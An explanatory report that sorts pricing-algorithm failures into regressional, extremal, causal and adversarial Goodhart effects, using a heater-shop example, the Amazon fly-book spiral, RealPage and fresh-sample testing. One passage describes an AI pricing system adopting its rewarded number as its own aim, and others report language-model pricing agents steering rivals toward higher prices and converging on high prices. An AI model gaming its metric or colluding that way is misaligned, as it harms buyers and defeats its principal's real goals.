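# Classifying pricing algorithm failures by variety of Goodhart effect

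## What a Goodhart effect is and how pricing algorithms come to have one

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a measurable stand-in for a goal breaks the link between the two. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Pricing algorithms, the programs that set fares, room rates and shelf prices, can have Goodhart effects too. The principal, meaning the person or firm that the program serves, has the broad goal of making lasting profit within the law and without losing customers' trust. The program optimises a narrower number, called the metric or proxy, such as revenue this week.

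*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these effects into four varieties: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters to whoever has to repair a failed pricing system, because better sales data may correct a bad forecast but won't stop a rival from planting false prices.

### How a pricing algorithm works

*Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines its subject as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices". The programs use rules to turn data such as past sales, rivals' prices, stock levels and the weather into prices. The firm offers customers those prices, watches the results and adjusts.

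A pricing algorithm may follow a fixed rule, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a penny. Other algorithms learn from sales, and *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes one such procedure. In each batch of sales periods, the seller varies the price slightly around a central value to see how sales respond. It then fits a straight line to the data from that batch, calculates which price would bring in the most revenue if the line were accurate, moves the central price part of the way there, and starts a new batch.

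For example, a hardware shop might sell electric heaters at £30 and fit a line to recent sales that puts weekly demand at 80 − p heaters when the price is p pounds. Weekly revenue is then p(80 − p), which peaks at £1,600 when the price is £40 and the shop sells 40 heaters. A program that moves the price halfway to £40 raises it to £35, tries £34 and £36, and fits a new line. Economists call this procedure myopic because it looks for the best price in the current period and gives no weight to later periods.

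Experiments of this kind reach real shoppers. CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* describes a trial on the American grocery platform Instacart, in which software showed people different prices for the same goods from the same store and recorded who bought them. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports found that identical baskets cost some shoppers up to 23% more. Instacart disputed the findings, but said in December 2025 that it would stop using AI to let retailers charge customers different prices for the same item.

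Pricing systems use different inputs. A repricer, for example, resets a seller's price by rule, usually based on rivals' prices. Spann and colleagues cite a 2016 study of Amazon which found that a third of the sellers of best-selling products probably used some form of algorithmic pricing.

Airlines and hotels have a fixed stock of seats or rooms to sell before a date, so they practise revenue management. In the simplest case, where the seller knows the demand, the rule in *Close the Gaps* (2011) is to charge the higher of the revenue-maximising price and the price that just sells out the stock. A hotel with the heater shop's demand line would charge £55 if it had twenty-five rooms. If it had sixty, it would charge £40 and leave twenty empty.

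Surge pricing, familiar from Uber, raises fares automatically when ride requests exceed available drivers.

The newest kind is the language-model agent, a general-purpose text model that sets prices on instructions in ordinary language. Earlier learning algorithms often needed long training, but a language model can start work without costly training for the particular market, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each model was told to maximise long-run cumulative profit and was given its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), the number of firms and the permitted price range. Every period it also received a table of the last twenty periods and its own short notes from the period before. It was not told how demand depended on price.

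*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that, against simple undercutting rules, the agents quickly learned to post a high price so that the rules would raise theirs in response, though they had no specific training for such tasks. Language models can also choose the rule that a simpler program then applies. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), the more advanced models arrived at higher prices than people did in most versions of the experiment. Some shopkeepers already use such agents. According to Financial Express' *AI gives kirana stores a pricing edge*, the manager of a dried-fruit shop in Bengaluru has connected several to the stock records, and they suggest prices that can beat the online platforms while protecting a fixed margin.

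### Why firms pursue a metric

Firms can measure progress toward their goal only slowly, or not at all. A shop may need several winters to find out whether higher heater prices drove away regular customers, but its pricing program needs a score within days. Mark Billige, chief executive of the consultancy Simon-Kucher, told Spann and colleagues that firms have plenty of numbers on prices but nothing similar on quality, perception or value. Kevin Bright, formerly McKinsey's head of pricing in Europe, told them that reputational risk was foremost in managers' minds. If both are right, firms' pricing data contain little about the risk that most worries their managers.

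In other cases a better number exists, but the firm running the algorithm can't get it. Online platforms that offer pricing tools to their sellers don't have accurate information on the sellers' marginal costs, and they earn a fixed share of revenue. Spann and colleagues explain that this gives platforms an incentive to build tools that maximise the sellers' revenue rather than their profit. If each heater costs the shop £20, weekly profit at price p is (p − 20)(80 − p), which peaks at £900 when the price is £50. At £40, the price that maximises revenue, the profit is £800.

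Spann and colleagues also suggest tying the algorithm to customer lifetime value, an estimate of what a customer will be worth to the firm over the whole relationship. This is closer to the goal, but it is still an estimate, so the algorithm optimizes a metric rather than the goal itself.

A gap like the £100 between the two heater prices exists before any optimising begins, whereas Goodhart was describing how optimising affects a relationship that had seemed reliable.

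### Goodhart's sentence

A bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia traces Goodhart's law to a paper that Goodhart presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The paper dealt with the new approach to monetary management that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of the paper, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running this approach "troublesome and at times unhappy". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he described the sentence about statistical regularities as a throwaway remark.

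The sentence gives no mechanism, but Manheim and Garrabrant describe four in a common notation. A state s is a possible situation, which for the shop means a set of prices and the resulting trade. G(s) is the state's value to the principal, and M(s) is its score on the metric. The principal can't observe G(s), so it accepts only states where M(s) ≥ c, and it optimises harder by raising the threshold c.

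### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Suppose the metric equals the goal plus random error:

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

A high M is then partly a high G and partly a lucky error, so selecting for a high M selects for both. This is called regressional Goodhart. Suppose the shop tries a new price on each of forty products for a week and keeps the prices that raised revenue most. Some of those prices are better, but one was kept only because a school happened to need thirty brooms that week. If true gains and luck both follow a normal distribution around zero, the expected true gain is M · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ²), where σ_G² is the variance of the true gains. With equal variances, a price that measured £200 above average is worth about £100 above average.

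Keeping the high scorers is still sensible because they are better than the rest on average, even though they tend to fall short of their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this shortfall. The result is this mild only because of the normal curve, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely.

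Extremal Goodhart arises when pursuing a high M leads to conditions unlike those in which the link between M and the goal was observed. One of its two forms is model insufficiency, where the metric rests on a simplified relationship that is nearly right in the familiar range but wrong outside it. In the paper's notation, M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is the error from the simplification.

The heater shop's demand line, fitted to prices between £30 and £40, is a simplification of this kind. The program uses the line and the unit cost to find the price with the highest forecast profit. It chooses £50, where the line predicts thirty sales and a profit of £900. But above £45 a mail-order firm is cheaper, so the shop sells only eight heaters and makes £240. At £40 it would have made the £800 that the line predicted.

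In a change of regime, the shop could have learned the ordinary relationship perfectly and still fail, because a different one holds past some point a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

In ordinary weeks, higher revenue at the shop goes with satisfied customers. Revenue exceeds anything in the records only in a freezing week when the gas supply is down. People then pay £150 for a heater because they have to, and they remember it afterwards, so y is far below x. An outside event like this can take the program beyond the conditions in its records, and so can the program's own search. Both cases count as extremal.

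*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation, which estimates within the range of the data, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which estimates outside it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

### Selection, intervention and causal Goodhart

Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, which means choosing among existing options by their metric value without changing how the metric and the goal are related. Intervention means acting on the market in a way that changes the causes of the metric or the goal. An owner who renews the leases of the branches that had the highest revenue last year is selecting, while one who orders every branch to hold a clearance sale is intervening.

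This line is blurry in pricing because every price change is an act of some kind. One workable test is whether the old records still describe the customers after the change. If the program picks £36 over £34 because £36 did better last week, and shoppers behave as before, the choice amounts to selection. If shoppers learn from nightly price changes to wait for the dip, the program has altered the behaviour it was measuring.

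In causal Goodhart, the principal's own intervention changes or bypasses what linked the metric to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind-speed model used to choose sites for windmills. Building enough windmills in one area changes the wind, so the earlier relationship no longer applies. This can happen even if nobody misunderstood anything. Their paper distinguishes three cases by where the intervention occurs.

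- With a shared cause, X drives both goal and metric, and the principal sets X to its maximum. The number of people who come through the door drives both this week's revenue and the later custom that makes for lasting profit. If the shop papers the town with vouchers so that the door never stops swinging, both may rise. But only error now separates one week from another, and revenue no longer shows the owner which weeks built up the business.
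- With an intermediary, the goal drives X and X drives the metric. Customers' trust brings repeat visits, which bring revenue. A subscription with a stiff cancellation fee holds the visits at a high level whether or not anyone trusts the shop, so revenue becomes independent of trust.
- In metric manipulation the principal sets M directly and leaves everything else alone. A Sunday-night sale that merely pulls Monday's purchases into this week's total comes close to this.

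A failure is causal only if the owner intervenes, so a mistaken belief about causes isn't enough. Suppose cold weather drives heater revenue and the owner has ignored it. If the owner only selects, the weather acts as extra noise and makes regressional Goodhart worse. If the weather behaves differently from the error the owner had assumed, the result is an extremal problem instead.

Garrabrant had proposed the four varieties on his own in 2017, with a narrower definition of causal Goodhart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group, repeated his wording in *New paper*, its announcement of the 2018 paper. Under that definition, causal Goodhart occurs when the correlation between proxy and goal is non-causal, so that intervening on the proxy may fail to affect the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes much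 the same narrow definition to the 2018 paper.

The two definitions differ when a price change breaks a causal link. Suppose selling more heaters brings a shop lasting profit because buyers come back for spare parts. The shop then cuts the price so far that it draws bargain hunters who never return. The 2017 definition doesn't cover this case because the original link between sales and profit was causal, but the 2018 definition does because the price cut broke that link by changing who was buying. Price changes often work this way, so this report uses the wider 2018 definition.

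### Adversarial Goodhart, and who counts as the regulator

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own, who exploits the metric or the rule built on it. The second party may act without any encouragement. Suppose the shop's program gives the best promotional slots to the goods that sold most last month, on the theory that sales show what customers like. A supplier who knows this has friends buy its kettles. Manheim and Garrabrant model the situation, with R for the regulator and A for the agent, as

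M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X

where X is the part of the regulator's metric that has nothing to do with the regulator's goal. The agent favours states in which its own gain and a high X coincide. In the paper's example the agent's metric has no correlation with the agent's goal across all states. Once the regulator keeps only the states with a high M_R, a positive correlation appears, and the regulator's selection ends up doing the agent's work.

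Alternatively, the regulator itself creates the incentive, and the agent's goal becomes G_A + M_R, its original goal plus the metric. The paper calls the result a cobra effect, after a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the shop, branch managers who earn commission on weekly revenue could sell to relatives on Saturday and take the goods back on Tuesday.

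*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the law's namesake, studies a prediction model trained on honest data and then applied to people who can alter their data at a cost. When the cost rises with the square of the alteration, people change each input in proportion to its weight in the model, and the resulting bias grows with the sum of the squared weights. A shop that computed personal discounts from browsing history would have this bias once customers worked out which clicks earned a discount.

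In the paper, "regulator" means whoever optimises the metric, not a public authority. In pricing, that is the principal together with its algorithm. An "agent" is any other party whose actions affect the metric, such as drivers on a ride-hailing platform, buyers or rival sellers. The classification can depend on who has which role. In the paper's example, a teacher who changes pupils' grades commits metric manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, but the case is adversarial if someone else is.

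An AI system that receives a pricing target from a firm is part of the regulator as long as it only carries out the principal's search for a better price. If it has aims of its own, or adopts the rewarded number as its aim and finds its own ways of raising it, it is in the same position as the branch managers on commission.

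## Deciding whether a pricing failure is a Goodhart effect at all

A pricing failure counts as a Goodhart effect only if the program was optimising a metric, doing so broke a link between the metric and the goal, and the goal was the principal's own. Some large failures fail one of these conditions. Classifying them under the four varieties would lead the principal to look for better data or a better target when the remedy is a price cap, a software patch or a court order.

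### The case record

An investigator should settle five things before classifying a pricing failure. The right-hand column gives them for the heater shop that charged £150 during the gas failure.

| Entry | What to establish | The heater shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal harmed | Who lost by the failure, and whether the program set prices on that person's behalf | The owner, whose customers resented the price |
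| Metric | The number the program tried to raise | Revenue this week |
| Powers | Everything the program could change, and the limits on it | Heater prices, with no upper limit |
| Other parties | Who else could affect the metric, and what they knew about the program | Customers and a mail-order firm |
| Timeline | When the optimising began, when metric and goal parted, and what else happened around then | The gas failed, the price rose, and complaints followed |

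The powers entry should cover what the program could have changed as well as what it did change. A program that only picks from an approved list of prices can't have added a cancellation fee to keep customers from leaving, so an investigator who finds such a fee has to look for the person who added it.

The timeline shows whether the measure and the goal were ever linked. The heater shop's £100 shortfall from pursuing revenue existed from the first day, so it isn't a Goodhart effect. If customers began leaving before the shop switched the program on, something else caused it.

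Naming the harmed party is harder when several firms share a system. Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 American apartments and licensed rent-setting software from RealPage. The apartment's owner, the manager and the software company each have their own goals, and the owners may also compete with one another for tenants. Under a proposed antitrust settlement, Willow Bridge's own pricing product may not pool data from different owners, even when all of them are its clients, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). A price that suits one owner can cost another money, so each principal needs a separate record.

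### When the firm has not disclosed its metric

A government can sometimes force disclosure. The proposed settlement requires Willow Bridge to hand over documents on how its pricing product was trained and how it calculates prices, and to let officials inspect the code. An outsider has to rely on licence agreements, sales material and court filings.

Those documents often describe a system's forecasts in more detail than its target. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on RealPage, one model in the company's software predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit, and two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew. These forecasts are inputs to the rent calculation, but they don't show what it is designed to maximise. The industry calls such software "revenue management", so it is reasonable to infer that the target is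 rental revenue, but the record should mark this as an inference.

The prices themselves are a second source of evidence. If an outsider knows the heater shop's demand line and its £20 unit cost, a price that settles at £40 suggests the program is maximising revenue, and one that settles at £50 suggests it is maximising profit. Without the cost, £40 is ambiguous, because it would also maximise profit for a shop whose heaters cost nothing to supply. A change in cost helps to distinguish the two objectives. If the wholesale price rises by £10, a program that maximises profit raises its price from £50 to £55, while one that maximises revenue stays at £40.

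Investigators shouldn't infer the metric from the harm. If the only evidence that a program pursued short-term revenue is that customers left, investigators can't use that metric to explain why customers left. When two metrics fit the evidence, investigators should classify the failure under each. If the classification is the same, it doesn't matter that the firm hasn't disclosed which metric it used. Otherwise, they should record both classifications and identify the document that would show which metric the program used.

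### Prices that no metric guided

In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he worked out the cause by reloading the page. The next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million. By the end of that day one of the sellers, bordeebook, was asking $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times the price of the other, profnath. The ratio had been exactly the same when he first looked. Once a day profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook went back up to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

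0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price rises by about 26.8% each round. At one round a day, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, or less than eight weeks (100 × 1.2684⁵² ≈ 23.4 million).

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the price. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook then lowered its own to $134.97.

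Nothing in this pattern suggests that either program was optimizing a score. Each multiplied the other's price by a constant. For a program designed to maximize revenue, a week without a sale would have been a reason to cut the price, but these two applied the same rule even at $23 million. In other cases, an investigator can check whether different sales figures would have changed the program's price. Here they apparently would not have, so there was no metric and no Goodhart effect. Eisen attributed the failure to the lack of a "built-in sanity check", and a maximum price would have stopped the spiral.

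This verdict holds even if bordeebook was using profnath's price as a proxy for its own cost. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in, which would explain why it always asked more than profnath. The proxy would then have failed badly, but not because of optimisation, since bordeebook only used profnath's price as an input and wasn't trying to make it as high as possible.

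The verdict would change if bordeebook had chosen 1.270589 by trying many multipliers and keeping the one that earned the most. That would have been optimisation, and the spiral would have pushed a rule that did well in ordinary markets into conditions where it no longer worked. The next step would then be to test the case for extremal Goodhart. Eisen found no sign of such tuning, though 1.270589 is an unusually precise number for a person to pick.

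### Software that did not follow its instructions

When the product of two rules' multipliers is below 1, the rules push prices down in the same way. This may partly explain what happened to British sellers on 12 December 2014. Between 7 and 8 pm, goods from sellers who used a tool called RepricerExpress went on sale on Amazon's UK site for as little as a penny.

Channel 4 News spoke to the owner of a video games retailer that had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods for *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). One merchant claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*. Sellers who posted their own parcels could cancel orders, and Amazon said it wouldn't penalise them, but orders already sent were much harder to undo. The tool's website had called the service "risk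 free and safe in every way". The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* quotes an apology from the tool's chief executive.

Accounts of the cause differ. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing* reports that the software was meant never to price below the seller's minimum but somehow did. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the price drops to a self-reinforcing loop that repriced goods down to a penny. Both could be true, since a loop may have driven prices down to the minimum and a fault may then have let them fall below it.

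The tool's price log could show whether the cause was a loop or a simple error. A loop would leave a series of cuts, while a simple error would take a £20 game to a penny in one step. If each cut were a penny, a loop would need 1,999 of them to get there, or about one every two seconds for an hour.

Neither account describes a Goodhart effect, which requires a program that works as designed and does harm by succeeding at its target. If the program ignored the sellers' minimum prices, it failed to follow their instructions, and the remedy was to fix it. If the repricers were only undercutting one another, no metric was involved, as with the fly book.

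Some bugs do belong in the classification. Suppose the heater shop's till counts refunds as sales, and its program gives the best discounts to the goods with the most recorded revenue. The program will come to favour goods that people buy and return, so optimising makes the fault in the metric worse. A bug belongs if the program would have arrived at it because it scored well, which rules out the penny listings because they didn't improve any score.

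### A metric that served the principal and harmed others

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. In August 2024 the federal government and several states sued the company under antitrust law, and in January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants, including Willow Bridge. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private data, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. The software also had rules called guardrails, which overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents above the competitive level. The plaintiffs allege that RealPage and the landlords knew the design would align their prices, and that they spoke of a rising tide that raises all ships.

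If this is right, the software served the landlords, raising their revenue and presumably their profit at the tenants' expense. In the renters' own lawsuit, the formula for dividing the settlement uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*.

The court in that lawsuit has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. On 15 October 2026 it gave final approval to settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers pay $359.9 million without admitting liability. The case against RealPage, which is not a party to these settlements, continues (Realtid, *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*), although the headline of Strupp's (2026) report on the approval, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, makes the litigation sound finished. Two days before the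 approval, Beck (2026), in *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*, reported that the judge would hear state attorneys general's objections to a possible further settlement but wouldn't let them into the negotiations.

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. Its lawyer denied any wrongdoing in a statement printed in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. A later Department of Justice filing refers to a final judgment against the company as already entered. The states have told the court that the settlement doesn't affect their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia is suing separately, but the judge there has cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date, according to *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial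 Delayed* (Monterose, 2026). New York passed a law against software like RealPage's, but a federal court has temporarily blocked part of it, according to *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 2026).

A landlord's settlement payment is weak evidence of a Goodhart effect, though the landlord could argue that revenue diverged from its real goal of lasting profit within the law. Landlords agreed to supply their private data when they signed the licence, and that sharing is a large part of what the government objected to. The legal risk therefore came with the product, not from the search for higher revenue. A landlord would have a much stronger claim if its program had started with public data and then learned by itself to use rivals' private figures.

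### Algorithmic coercion

RealPage is an awkward example because its legality is in dispute. A theoretical model by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay makes the same point without any agreement between the firms. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, consider two firms that sell similar products. One has an algorithm that reacts to its rival's price at once and that the firm rarely reprograms. The rival changes its price more slowly and simply maximises its profit for the current period. In their numerical example, production costs nothing and each firm sells

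quantity = 1 − 0.75 × own price + 0.5 × rival's price

Each firm charges 1.00 if they set prices at the same moment, and each would charge 2.00 in a perfect cartel. The fast firm can earn more than in either case by committing to a rule. It charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. Otherwise it charges (2 + rival's price)/3, its most profitable reply.

Suppose the rival cuts its price from 2.15 to 1.80 to win customers. The algorithm drops its own price to 1.27 before the cut can attract anyone, and the rival's profit falls from 0.76 to 0.51. The rival's best alternative to 2.15 is 1.14, which also earns it 0.76, so it gains nothing by leaving the price the fast firm wants.

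| Outcome | Prices (fast firm, rival) | Profits (fast firm, rival) | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Cartel | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coercion | 1.93, 2.15 | 1.21, 0.76 | 0.98 |

The fast firm earns 61% more than under competition, and the rival is no worse off. Buyers bear the whole cost, paying about twice the competitive price, and Brown and MacKay show that they can end up worse off than under a cartel. The rival doesn't need to understand what is happening to it. In simulations where it only learns from its own results, prices quickly move to the coercive level.

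These figures come from the extreme case of instant reaction and full commitment. A firm that reprices every fifteen minutes against a rival that reprices every hour has a speed advantage of 0.75 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. With full commitment, it can still earn more than its share of a cartel's profits, which takes an advantage of roughly 0.5. It can't push the rival's price above the cartel price, which takes about 0.8. Whether any real company does this is unknown. MacKay said in WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion’* (2026) that the research hadn't looked into which companies use the practice.

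MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market without collusion. In such a case, the firm's metric and its goal rise together, so the algorithm has not failed from the firm's point of view.

### Whose goal counts

One can reasonably argue that these cases are Goodhart effects with the public as principal. Societies let firms pursue profit partly because, under competition, a firm usually earns more by serving its customers better. That makes profit a rough public metric for service. Coercion breaks the link, because the fast firm's profit rises while its customers pay more for less. On this view, the case would be adversarial, with the firm as the agent. The same reasoning would apply to language-model pricers that settle on high prices together.

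Treating the public as the principal makes the definition too broad. Renters, rivals and suppliers all have goals that a landlord's revenue doesn't track. If anyone who loses by a price can be the principal, every high price is a Goodhart effect and the term no longer identifies a particular kind of failure. The public also didn't choose the program's target and isn't running the search. In the RealPage case, part of the alleged harm came from guardrails that overrode the model, so some of it would fall outside the definition even with the public as principal.

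The two diagnoses also lead to different repairs. An owner who learns that a program is damaging the owner's own goal has good reason to fix it. A landlord who collects more than the competitive rent has no such reason, so outside pressure is needed. RealPage's federal settlement generally bars the software from using competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. It also restricts training to data that are at least twelve months old and not from active leases, requires any limits on price rises and price cuts to be symmetrical, and requires a monitor for three years. These terms restrict which data the software may use and what it may do with them, and they would make sense whatever metric it optimized.

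From here on, the goal that counts is the principal's, and harm to other people counts only as far as that goal covers it. The goal can still include customers' interests. A shop that wants to keep its customers' trust has failed by its own standard when they feel cheated, and a city council that prices its own car parks is acting for its residents. Evidence of the goal should date from before the failure, because almost any firm will say after a scandal that it had always put its customers first.

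A competition authority that still wants to treat the public as principal can do so in a second record, provided it states which metric the public was relying on and who was optimising that metric.

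## Testing for selection on estimation error

Once the case record shows that a program was optimising a metric for its principal, the simplest explanation to check is regressional Goodhart, in which the chosen price did well partly by luck. This can happen even if every measurement was sound and shoppers behaved as before.

### Twenty candidate prices

Suppose a large online retailer tries twenty candidate prices for an electric heater, each on its own random group of visitors. The true effects on revenue, relative to the current price, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, so about two thirds of them lie between −1% and +1%. Few visitors buy a heater, so chance variation in each group's sales adds an error with a standard deviation of 2% to each measured effect.

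The variances of independent quantities add up, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24%. The highest of twenty draws from a normal curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning price at about +4.2%. But only a fifth of the variance comes from true differences between the prices. The expected true effect of a price is therefore its measured effect multiplied by

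1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5

and the winner delivers about +0.8% on average.

The overstatement arises because the retailer chose a price after seeing the results. If it had picked any one of the prices before the trial, that price's measured effect would on average have equalled its true effect.

This calculation treats the twenty true effects as unrelated, although a heater would sell almost equally well at £39 and £40. Pricing programs use that similarity when they fit a demand line through all their results, which reduces the error but still leaves the forecast too high. Suppose true weekly demand is 80 − p, as at the heater shop, and the program's estimate of the 80 has an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 8. If the estimate is a, the program charges a/2 and forecasts revenue of a²/4. Over many estimates, the forecasts average £1,616 and the actual revenue averages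 £1,584. The best price would bring in £1,600.

### The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. People who rank options by estimated value and take the highest should expect disappointment "even if the value estimates are unbiased". In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the average disappointment would be about 2.04.

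The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixes a simulation error that made the original paper's disappointment figures much too low, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54.

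People who run experiments on websites usually call selection on estimation error the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. In *Winner's Curse*, a study at Airbnb, Lee and Shen (2018) examined the resulting bias in a company's estimate of the total effect of the features it has launched. A company that launches its winners and adds up their measured gains also adds up their lucky errors. Running more experiments doesn't remove the bias, because the winners' errors mostly point the same way and don't cancel out. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the bias would persist even with infinitely many experiments, as long as each had a finite sample.

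Larger samples in each experiment help because they raise statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, shows that the bias shrinks as power rises. Low power is especially harmful when a firm accepts only statistically significant results. With the retailer's 2% error, a measured gain has to reach about 3.9% to pass the usual threshold. A price that truly adds 1% will seldom reach it, and when it does, the measured gain will be at least about 3.9 times the true one.

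In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse*, Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues (2026) re-tested published gains from four kinds of change to web pages, including rounded buttons and changes to the coupon-code field. They ran eight A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to random groups of users, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Vermeer and colleagues think that many of the earlier estimates came from experiments with less than 50% power. None of the tests changed a price, but a firm that tests prices on a website faces the same statistical problem.

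### The fresh-sample test

A retailer can test for this kind of failure by measuring the gain from the winning price again on new customers, under the same conditions and with nobody reacting to the price. If the gain shrinks, the retailer had selected on estimation error. If the gain holds up in the new sample and disappears only after launch, the failure has another cause.

The restrictions are needed because results can fail to repeat for several reasons. MIT's *How to avoid a “winner’s curse” for social programs* separates cases where the second trial was run differently from cases where random variation alone explains the change. A retailer can remove most other differences by showing the current price to another group during the retest. A cold week then raises heater sales in both groups, so the comparison still holds. The winning price should also go to the same small share of visitors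 as before, since a price that everyone sees may prompt a rival to respond or teach customers to wait for a discount. The price must also be one the retailer has tried. The heater shop took its £50 price from its demand line without trying it, so there was no earlier result to repeat, and the failure belongs with the extremal cases.

By this standard, the eight replications are good but imperfect evidence that the original results were due to luck, because they were run on other websites with different users. Vermeer and colleagues accept that some of the changes may have larger effects in certain conditions, but they think underpowered experiments are the more likely explanation.

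A single retest of the same size is too noisy to settle much. In the twenty-price example, the winner would match or beat its original +4.2% about one time in sixteen, and it would show a loss about one time in three, even though it is slightly better than the old price. Reducing the error from 2% to 0.5% takes sixteen times as many visitors.

Retesting all twenty prices gives more information with the same number of visitors per price. If luck explains the first ranking, results at both ends should move toward the average. The price that came last, at −4.2%, should improve to about −0.8%, and the winner should fall back. If shoppers have instead become more sensitive to price, the high prices will do worse than before and the low ones better, regardless of their first ranking.

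Investigations often begin long after launch, when the original conditions have gone, but the investigator can still use the records of the original trial. The investigator splits the trial's visitors into two random halves, picks the winner in one half and measures its result in the other. Both halves shopped in the same weeks and faced the same rivals, so they differ only by chance. In the example, the winner would show about +5.6% in the half used to pick it and +0.6% in the other. This gap is wider than in the full trial because smaller groups have larger errors, so the split somewhat overstates the role of chance.

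Timing helps too. A shortfall caused by luck is there in full from the first day, whereas customers and rivals need time to learn.

Regressional Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, covers more than sampling luck. It also includes errors that recur in every sample, which the investigator can't detect by drawing a fresh one. Suppose the retailer promotes the products with the highest recorded revenue, and some of them also have many returns. A second sample would show the same high revenue and frequent returns, so the investigator has to compare the metric with something closer to the goal, such as profit after refunds. If returns were just as frequent before the promotion, the retailer selected products with a large existing error, and the failure is still regressional.

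### Disappointment and loss

A retailer that expected 4.2% and got 0.8% forecast badly, but may still have made the best available choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate forecast error from the quality of the choice by measuring regret, which is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. The best of the twenty prices would add about 1.9% on average, so the retailer's regret is about one percentage point, while its forecast error is more than three.

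Correcting the forecast wouldn't reduce that regret. All twenty measurements are equally precise, so a correction shrinks them by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that picking the highest scorer gave the lowest regret when the options truly differed, and that the choice didn't matter when they didn't differ.

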